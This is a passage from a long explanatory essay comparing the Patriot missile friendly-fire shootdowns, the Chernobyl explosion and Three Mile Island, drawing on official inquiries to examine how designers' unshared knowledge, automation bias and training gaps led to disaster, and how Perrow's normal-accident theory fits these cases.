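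Ding's explanation of the false track is that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a missile that was not there. If that happened on 2 April, the second battery's report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed to the crews, because the two radars may have created the error together.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

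During the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. The Board considers the system's largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to these conditions.

The ratio matters because even a very reliable system makes some mistakes if it has enough opportunities. Patriots shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only eleven targets, so almost one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the proportion would have been about one in 450. A crew who judged the system by how well it handled real missiles would therefore learn little about how far to trust it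 when missiles were scarce.

Narrower criteria would also have carried a risk. Bode and Watts point out that a system with a very precise definition of a missile may miss a real one that flies slightly slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. How broad the definition should be depends on what else is in the sky, and the programmers could not know that for every future war.

Each war exposed a different assumption in the Patriot system that its crews could not see. In 1991, the software worked well enough only if crews moved or restarted their batteries often, and nothing warned them when the range gate was hundreds of metres off. In 2003, the automatic mode made most sense where nearly everything approaching was hostile, and the symbol for an anti-radiation missile did not show how loosely the object fitted that description. By contrast, a trained crew operating the launcher that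 shot down MH17 could be expected to know how crude its labels were.

Other people already knew about some of the weaknesses behind the 2003 failures. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had shown the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. The identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the equipment.

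### Trust in the automation

Hawley thinks the Army drew the wrong lesson from 1991. Its apparent success made it complacent, and it trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

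In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A team reviewed documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley summarises the team's findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, a job that people do badly. Crews relied on the computer more than its performance justified, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

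This is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result, and Hawley was assessing events that he had warned about. The British inquiry lists training as only one of several contributory factors, and working identification equipment would have saved the Tornado however much the crew trusted their computer. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the system. Hawley agrees that the causes went back to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. But he puts more weight on expertise than Ding does, and the inquiry gives him some support, since a crew who knew how often false alarms occurred might have waited a few seconds longer.

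Telling crews to be more suspicious is only a partial solution. Bode and Watts contrast the Patriot crews with the crew of the *Vincennes*, who disregarded correct information from their instruments before shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Operators have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which requires understanding how it classifies targets.

### What changed afterwards

The clock error was fairly simple to fix. The new software compensated for it, and the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems.

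The problems of 2003 were harder to fix. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

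The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to an engagement. It provides the protection that commanders had wanted from keeping launchers on standby, but making a launcher ready no longer causes it to fire. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board also called for repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

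Training changed less than the equipment did. Crews now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that the courses were not much longer. His team demonstrated more demanding training, in which expert operators coached crews through difficult cases. The results were good, and units could later obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its teaching around the method. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they had the several years of practice they needed to become competent. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

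Friendly fire remains a problem for other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg*, after months of Houthi missile attacks on Navy ships, shot down an American F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

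## The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. It was an RBMK, a type built only in the Soviet Union. Its designers had known for more than two years that in some conditions an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, but nobody had explained this to the operators who pressed the shutdown button that night.

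The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, examined the causes in two IAEA reports. In the first, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, it mainly blamed the operators. In the second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet nuclear industry. INSAG-7 includes two Soviet expert reports from 1991. A commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former Chernobyl engineer, wrote one for the state safety regulator. The other came from a group led by Armen Abagyan that included the heads of institutes responsible for the reactor.

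### How an RBMK's power is controlled

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Power stays constant if, on average, exactly one neutron from each split causes another split. It rises if the average is higher and falls if it is lower. Reactivity measures how far this average is above or below one. Operators adjust it with control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pushing rods in lowers the reactivity and pulling them out raises it.

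People can control a reactor because a small share of the neutrons, well under one per cent, appear seconds after an atom splits. As long as the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. If the reactivity exceeds the delayed neutrons' share, the other neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Engineers call the delayed neutrons' share β and often use it as a unit of reactivity.

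Slow neutrons split uranium more easily than fast ones. In most Western power reactors, the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, while the water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, but the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so reactivity rises. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the amount of steam. If it is positive, more steam means more power, which makes more steam.

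Other effects work against this, such as hotter fuel absorbing more neutrons. At high power these effects outweighed the effect of the steam, so a small rise in power tended to correct itself. According to INSAG-1, the steam had the stronger effect below about 20 per cent of full power.

The void coefficient also grew as the fuel aged. A new RBMK core contained about 240 extra absorbers, which operators gradually removed to make the fuel last longer. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the measured effect of steam on reactivity was slightly negative with 211 of these absorbers in place but +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had one left in April 1986. The designers had calculated that if a burst pipe emptied the core of water, reactivity would rise by 2β and then fall until the reaction stopped. INSAG-7 reports that later calculations gave a rise of 5β, enough to send the power out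 of control.

### Why a shutdown could raise the power

Most of an RBMK's 211 control rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the section that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was raised, the displacer kept water out of the space beneath the absorbing section. Water also absorbs neutrons, so lowering the rod had a greater effect when the absorber replaced graphite than it would have had if the absorber replaced water.

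The graphite displacers, often called "tips", were about four and a half metres long. When an operator fully withdrew a rod, its displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. If the rod then went back in, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity fell in the upper part of the core and rose in the lower part. At 0.4 metres per second, the rods took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water and 18 seconds to insert fully.

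This mattered little if only a few rods started from the top. If nearly all of them did, they could add reactivity at the bottom faster than they removed it at the top. The core's size made this worse, because distant parts could behave almost like separate reactors, with one surging while another died down.

Operators therefore needed to know how much absorbing capacity was still in the core. The operating reactivity margin measured this as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. Two half-inserted rods might count as roughly one, for example, depending on where the neutrons were. In steady operation at full power, the margin was supposed to be 26 to 30 rods. The chief engineer could authorise a lower figure, but at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once.

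Calculations made after the accident showed that the shutdown system's effect depended strongly on this margin. With a margin of about 30 rods, the system quickly removed a lot of reactivity. With 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The night of the test

The test was meant to help solve a safety problem. If the station lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power the cooling pumps in the meantime. They should have tested this before the reactor entered service in December 1983. A trial on the neighbouring reactor in 1982 had failed because the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough.

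The test was to run just before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. Operators began reducing power at 1.06 a.m. on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods, and reached half power before 4 a.m. By 7.10 a.m. the calculated margin had fallen to 13.2 rods.

The margin had shrunk because of xenon, a gas that forms in used fuel and absorbs neutrons strongly. A running reactor destroys much of its xenon, but after a cut in power the gas builds up for several hours, and operators have to pull out rods to compensate. At 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kiev asked the station to postpone the test, so the reactor stayed at half power until the operators resumed the reduction at 11.10 p.m. By then the xenon had declined and the margin was back to 26.

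At 12.28 a.m. on 26 April, with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, the operators switched from one automatic control system to another. Power fell to 30 megawatts. INSAG first attributed this to an operator's mistake, but by 1992 it thought the equipment might have been at fault. The drop caused xenon to build up again, and the operators pulled out more rods to raise the power. By 1.03 they had steadied it at 200 megawatts, less than a third of the planned minimum, and they decided to go ahead with the test.

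The operators also started two more cooling pumps, so that all eight were running. With so much water flowing and so little heat to carry away, the core contained very little steam, and the water entering it was only about three degrees below boiling. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of new steam, especially near the bottom of the core. At 1.22.30 the reactivity margin was equivalent to between six and eight control rods.

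At 1.23.04 the operators closed the steam valves to the turbine. The four pumps it powered began to slow down, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent. Reactor power did not rise noticeably, and the Shteynberg commission found no reading that required anyone to intervene.

An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1.23.40, for reasons the commission could not establish. He may have been shutting the reactor down at the end of the test, since the maintenance period was about to begin. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising too fast. In the commission's reconstruction, the displacers set off a power surge in the lower part of the core, and the overheated fuel shattered and burst some of the channels that held it. The sudden loss of pressure turned water to steam throughout the core, which added more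 reactivity.

The structure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels. If more burst, the pressure would lift the heavy cover plate and tear apart the remaining channels. Nine seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, an alarm indicated that at least one channel had broken. The control-room log entry for 1:24 a.m. records severe shocks, and the control rods had stopped before they were fully inserted.

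The size of the surge is still uncertain. In 1986 Soviet experts calculated a first peak of 100 times full power. Three later computer models, described in the Abagyan report, gave peaks between 3.5 and about 80 times the starting level of 200 megawatts, or roughly 700 to 16,000 megawatts. None reproduced the alarms that went off after three seconds. Five years after the accident, the reactor's own specialists still could not accurately model its behavior.

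### What the designers knew

Engineers had first seen the shutdown effect in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They saw it again during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded.

In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a cut in power might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". Specialists proposed removing the column of water below the displacers, studying accidents using the rods' measured behaviour and, in the meantime, limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw. The Shteynberg commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident.

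In February 1984, the chief designer's institute wrote to the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and require the others to be at least half a metre into the core. The limit was never added to the operating instructions, and the rods stayed as they were. INSAG-7 attributes this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit was also weak, since it would have allowed a margin of three to five rods when the existing minimum was 15.

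There had been earlier warnings. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, and the people running other RBMKs never learned the real causes. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system, and a ministry commission recommended further calculations to check whether the existing one was adequate. The RBMKs got a faster system only after the Chernobyl accident. A 1980 study by the chief designer's institute found that a smaller rod margin made the void coefficient more positive.

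The operators had a rule about the margin but no explanation of why it mattered for an emergency shutdown. The instructions described it as a way to keep power evenly distributed across the core, which was also a real concern. An operator who believed this was its only purpose could reasonably think that a low margin made the reactor awkward to control, without suspecting that it also affected the emergency shutdown. The margin was also hard to check. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result, and no alarm sounded if the figure was too low.

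The Army's Patriot specialists made a similar mistake when they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. The Chernobyl operators knew the number but not the reason for it. They needed to know the reason before they withdrew the rods, because by about 12.30 a.m. an emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core.

Chernobyl was largely a case of designers knowing something that operators did not, but the designers' knowledge was also incomplete. They had not calculated how the void coefficient behaved below half power or worked out how much damage the shutdown effect could do. The commission partly attributes this to poor Soviet computers, since models that could represent the core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident. A designer in the control room might have known enough to refuse to run the test but could not have predicted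 the explosion in detail.

The reactor was also outside its design envelope, though not through sabotage or some bizarre choice. Nobody had shown that it was safe at low power, yet the operating instructions required reducing power to 200 or 300 megawatts after certain faults. The commission described how such a reduction could have caused the same disaster without a test. If the reactor was at full power with an acceptable margin of 26 rods when an automatic reduction began, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods in about an hour, and a shutdown might then destroy the reactor. The long record of unheeded warnings fits Perrow's view that Chernobyl was not a normal accident.

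### Which rules the operators broke

In 1986 the Soviet government told the IAEA that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn or qualified most of the specific accusations:

| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
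| They ran too many pumps | No rule forbade running all eight, but the flow through some exceeded the limit |
| They disabled the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | Procedures required this at low power |
| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so |
| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They failed to reset one threshold, but a second level of protection still worked |
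| They ran the reactor with too small a rod margin | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The Shteynberg commission disagreed about the emergency cooling system and counted its complete disconnection as a violation. The commission and INSAG both concluded that the disconnection had no effect on the explosion. INSAG still criticised the operators for running the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the system off, which it saw as a sign that they did not take safety systems seriously enough.

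In 1986 INSAG wrote that the automatic reactor shutdown triggered by the turbines stopping "would have saved the reactor" if the crew had left it enabled. But it would have inserted the same control rods into the same core as the crew's emergency shutdown did. INSAG later thought that the automatic shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier.

The operators did violate the rule on the rod margin, and the violation was serious. Had they obeyed the rule, they would have shut the reactor down long before the test. The margin was below the required minimum whether that was 30 rods, as INSAG-1 stated, or 15, as the later report states. Specialists at another plant calculated the margin for 1:22:30 after the accident, using data from a magnetic tape, so INSAG-1 was wrong to state that a computer printout had clearly warned the operators just before the test. The operators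 probably knew that the margin was falling but not how low it was.

INSAG-7 still criticizes the operators, most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, instead of stopping to think. This criticism holds even if they did not know about the displacers. A crew that cannot bring a reactor to the state a test requires has learned that something differs from what the planners assumed, which is a good reason to stop.

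The operators do not seem to have been unusually careless or incompetent. Soviet psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better or worse than staff at other nuclear plants. The commission described a system of rewards and penalties that encouraged staff to put output before safety.

### Why the verdict changed

INSAG-1 relied heavily on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, where the chemist Valery Legasov presented the official Soviet account. INSAG's members had no way to check the rules that the crew had supposedly broken. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western industry representatives were keen to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. They pointed to differences in reactor design and also adopted the Soviet emphasis on human error.

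On 1 May 1986, days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to his director that the core's design, not the operators, had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that month, a group of experts at the power ministry also blamed the control rods and the void coefficient. In June, a scientific council chaired by Volkov's director nevertheless blamed the accident entirely on the staff, and the government took that version to Vienna.

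The Soviet account began to lose credibility when analysts abroad tried to reproduce the explosion. Using realistic figures for the void coefficient, some could not make the power rise as quickly as the Soviet experts had described, so they looked for another source of reactivity. Western analysts appear to have been the first to propose publicly that the control rods had added the reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987, and the Shteynberg commission published the history of the warnings in 1991.

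In the first account, the operator pressed the shutdown button too late to stop a surge that was already under way, whereas in the second, pressing it probably started the surge. INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet experts had disclosed the properties of the rods in 1986. The Shteynberg commission pointed out that within six weeks of the accident the authorities had announced a list of engineering changes, which made little sense if the staff were entirely to blame.

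INSAG-1 introduced the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and practices that put safety first, and found them lacking at Chernobyl. INSAG-7 extended the criticism to the designers, ministries and regulators. The state committee that supervised nuclear safety had existed for only three years at the time of the accident. The Shteynberg commission did not regard it as independent, because it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and produced the electricity.

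The later verdict is better supported because it draws on more evidence and explains the timing of the alarms. But INSAG called the insertion of the rods only "probably a decisive contributory factor" and thought that a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have started a similar accident in the same conditions. The reactor's design institute, which had an interest in the answer because it had designed the rods, argued in 1990 that they could not have done enough damage without some further trigger, such as failing pumps. The Shteynberg commission rejected this because nobody had produced calculations to support it and other studies had found that the pumps kept working.

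Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought INSAG-7 was still unfair to the operators. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served about three. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he disputed INSAG's claim that the high flow of water had brought boiling to the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in defending the operators, but he also had first-hand knowledge, and INSAG had already used his evidence about the drop in power. Even if he is right about the water, the evidence of a flaw in the control rods still stands.

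A fact file from the European Nuclear Society still gives the older explanation, that the accident happened because the crew switched off safety systems for the test. It also describes the reactor as prone to power surges, though.

### The death toll

INSAG-1 reported 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, later attributed 30 deaths to the accident's immediate effects. Two workers died from the explosion, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within months. Most had been fighting the fires or working at the plant that night.

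Nobody can count most of the later deaths, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. INSAG-1 predicted that over 70 years the accident would raise the number of cancers by no more than about 0.6 per cent among the 135,000 people evacuated. For most of the European Soviet Union, it predicted an increase of at most 0.15 per cent and probably nearer 0.03 per cent. Increases that small would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in cancer rates. The increase in thyroid cancer among children was detectable because the disease is normally rare at that age. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases among people exposed when young, many of them linked to the accident, and 15 had been fatal.

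Researchers estimate the long-term total by multiplying radiation doses by an assumed risk. The results depend heavily on whom they include:

- In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, made up of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people.
- The World Health Organization's 2006 estimate of up to 9,000 also covers people in less contaminated parts of those three countries.
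- Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated in 2006 that about 16,000 people across Europe would die by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000.
- Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament, put the worldwide figure at 30,000 to 60,000.
- Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 in the same year.

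The higher totals come largely from multiplying a tiny risk by hundreds of millions of people. This is valid if risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, an assumption that is common in radiation protection but hard to test. UNSCEAR declines to give a total for people who received low doses because it considers the uncertainty too great. Even by the lowest of these estimates, the accident was catastrophic in the number of deaths and the damage to a whole region.

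### What changed in the remaining reactors

The Soviet authorities kept the other RBMKs running but modified them considerably. INSAG-7 lists most of the changes, which addressed the void coefficient and the shutdown system.

Engineers put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core and began switching to more enriched fuel to make up for the neutrons these absorbed. Together with the larger rod margin, the absorbers reduced the reactivity added by losing the cooling water from about 5β to about 1β. New control rods had longer absorbing sections and left no column of water at the bottom for the graphite to push out. Full insertion now took 12 seconds instead of 18. A separate set of 24 fast rods could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

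The normal rod margin rose to between 43 and 48, and operators now had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 30. A display in the control room showed the current margin. Operators needed two keys to disable the emergency protection, and a new rule prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts.

Engineers had proposed many of these changes before the accident. The modified reactors still lacked a full Western-style containment building, and in 1991 their void coefficient was still positive, though much smaller. Ukraine shut down the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, and Lithuania closed its last RBMK in 2009. Seven RBMKs were still operating in early 2024, all in Russia.

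## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and about half of its core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from this accident. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that in some technologies, extra care and safety devices cannot rule out an unforeseen combination of small faults. If he is right, some accidents result from things nobody could have known in advance. But Three Mile Island is an awkward example for that claim, because almost the same sequence of events had occurred at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and an engineer had explained in writing where it could lead.

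### The first hours

The reactor had two separate water circuits. In the first, water under high pressure flowed through the core, grew very hot without boiling and passed its heat to the second. The water in the second circuit, called feedwater, boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank attached to the first circuit, normally held water with a cushion of steam above it that kept the pressure steady. No instrument measured how much water was in the reactor itself, so operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer.

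At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because of maintenance work on a blocked water purifier. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The water in the first circuit expanded because nothing was carrying its heat away. The pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended. Radioactive decay in the fuel was still producing about 6 per cent of its earlier heat, so it needed cooling.

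The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room indicated that it had shut. The 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny report, found that the light showed only the electrical command to the valve, not its position. The plant had installed the light a year earlier, after the valve had stuck open once before.

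Emergency feedwater pumps had started, but valves on both of their pipes were closed. Workers had shut them for a test two days before and apparently never reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. An operator noticed the closed valves after eight minutes. The commission thought the delay had little direct effect on the outcome but distracted the crew at a critical time.

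About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure set off high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumped roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first circuit. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising even though the reactor was losing water. The open valve at the top of the pressurizer was drawing water up into the tank, and as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil and the steam pushed more water into the tank.

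The operators concluded that the circuit had too much water. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a small disturbance could raise the pressure enough to break something. Two and a half minutes after the injection began, the operators shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

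There were signs that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew had got used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of a panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water, in 100 minutes. The large circulation pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and by 5.41 a.m. the operators had turned them all off. Soon after 6 a.m. the top of the core was no longer under water.

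At 6.22 the crew closed a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia entry on his theory, that the whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who had just arrived. Restoring steady cooling took until the evening. The containment building held, and the commission expected the escaped radiation to cause either no cancers or too few to detect.

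The commission found that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. It criticised the operators, engineers and supervisors for wrong decisions, but also found that their training had left them unprepared. It was convinced that, given the state of the training, procedures and control room, such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

### The warning from Davis-Besse

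On 24 September 1977, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, had also lost its feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators turned off the high-pressure injection. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so there was little heat to remove, and the fuel was undamaged.

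In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed telling every customer not to stop the injection until the pressure and temperature showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. Another department worried that this might fill the pressurizer completely. A manager asked for a decision in August but got no clear answer, and the company sent out no new instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island.

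Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before, and the company had not told its customers. Its training simulator could not show the pressurizer filling while the pressure fell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had also investigated the Davis-Besse plant. James Creswell, one of its inspectors, spent more than a year trying to get his superiors to take the plant's problems seriously, and met two of the commissioners only six days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

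Three Mile Island looks much more like Chernobyl than like an accident that surprised everyone. Someone at the reactor's manufacturer knew the danger and had a simple rule for avoiding it, but the rule never reached the operators. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was therefore not a normal accident and that ordinary management failures explain it well enough. Downer's point about hindsight, which a defender of Perrow could raise, has less force here than usual because Dunn had described the specific mistake, its likely result and the remedy before the accident.

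### Complexity and coupling

Cora Marrett, a sociologist on the Kemeny commission, asked Perrow for a short paper on the accident, and his theory grew out of that paper. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading, and the crew made things worse by doing what they had learned to do.

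Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. Parts may stand close together or share a power supply, and operators often have to infer their state from indirect readings. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in one place can appear somewhere unexpected. An assembly line, by contrast, is a "linear" system. If a machine in the middle breaks down, the stations after it run out of work, and the cause is easy to see.

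Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches others before people can step in. The steps have a fixed order and cannot wait, and there are few substitutes for anything that fails beyond those the designers planned. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can stop the water once the wall gives way, but it is linear because the cause of the failure is clear. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in many ways, but if a lecturer is ill someone else can teach the class, and a dean can usually reverse a bad decision.

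Perrow placed organisations and technologies on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport, some continuous production such as bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with several goals |

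Normal accidents, which Perrow also calls system accidents, happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity ensures that some combination of failures will surprise the operators, and tight coupling lets the failures spread before the operators understand them. Extra safeguards help less than one would expect, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Perrow calls these accidents normal because the possibility of them is built into the system, even though they are rare.

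Perrow also thinks these systems need two kinds of control that are hard to combine. They need central control because they are tightly coupled, so events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. They also need local control because they are complex, and if anyone can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, it is the people working closest to it. A plant that drills its operators in fixed responses will do well in the emergencies its managers foresaw and badly in the others. Letting operators improvise may help in unforeseen emergencies, but it risks worse responses to the foreseen ones. Perrow found no clear solution except redesigning the system, which would make it less efficient.

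Perrow therefore argues that where an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, society should abandon the technology, scale it back, or rebuild it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He says Canada's nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but much less efficient. Other researchers have since extended the theory to new fields, including AI.

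### The disasters Perrow leaves out

In Perrow's theory, a normal accident can happen even if nobody does anything seriously wrong. He therefore excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. In each case, he argues, designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided.

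Perrow calls the accidents his theory excludes component failure accidents, and considers them far more common. Pressure to produce makes them more likely, and so do investigations that blame the lowest-ranking people involved, because the owners can then retrain the operators and leave the system as it was. Three Mile Island, the theory's main example, was a close call that did far less damage than the disasters he excludes. The strongest evidence that advanced technology kills large numbers of people therefore comes mostly from avoidable accidents.

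Perrow does think one deadly case of friendly fire, like the Patriot shootdowns, fits his theory well. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and one of the fighters had flown past for a closer look. Scott Snook, who studied the case, found many small mistakes and mismatches between units, none enough to cause the disaster alone. Perrow regards most of the hundreds of corrective measures that followed as irrelevant.

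Bhopal led Perrow to add that luck helps determine whether an accident becomes a catastrophe. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a similar disaster over the decades, but only one did. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Those releases lacked some other condition, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood whose residents had no warning. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few people were at work and many townspeople had gone shopping. A long run without catastrophes may therefore be weak evidence of how often things go badly wrong.

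### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead at organisations that did dangerous, complicated work and hardly ever had a serious accident. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flying from aircraft carriers, which came closest to the "edge of the envelope" of all the activities they studied. The group also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity company that ran a nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini.

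An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded, moving deck. Rochlin and colleagues observed that nobody on or off the ship can know every task that safe flying requires. Crews cope by dividing the work among small groups that keep talking to one another, by training constantly and by having several people check the same thing. For example, at least three people can intervene in setting the cables that stop a landing jet.

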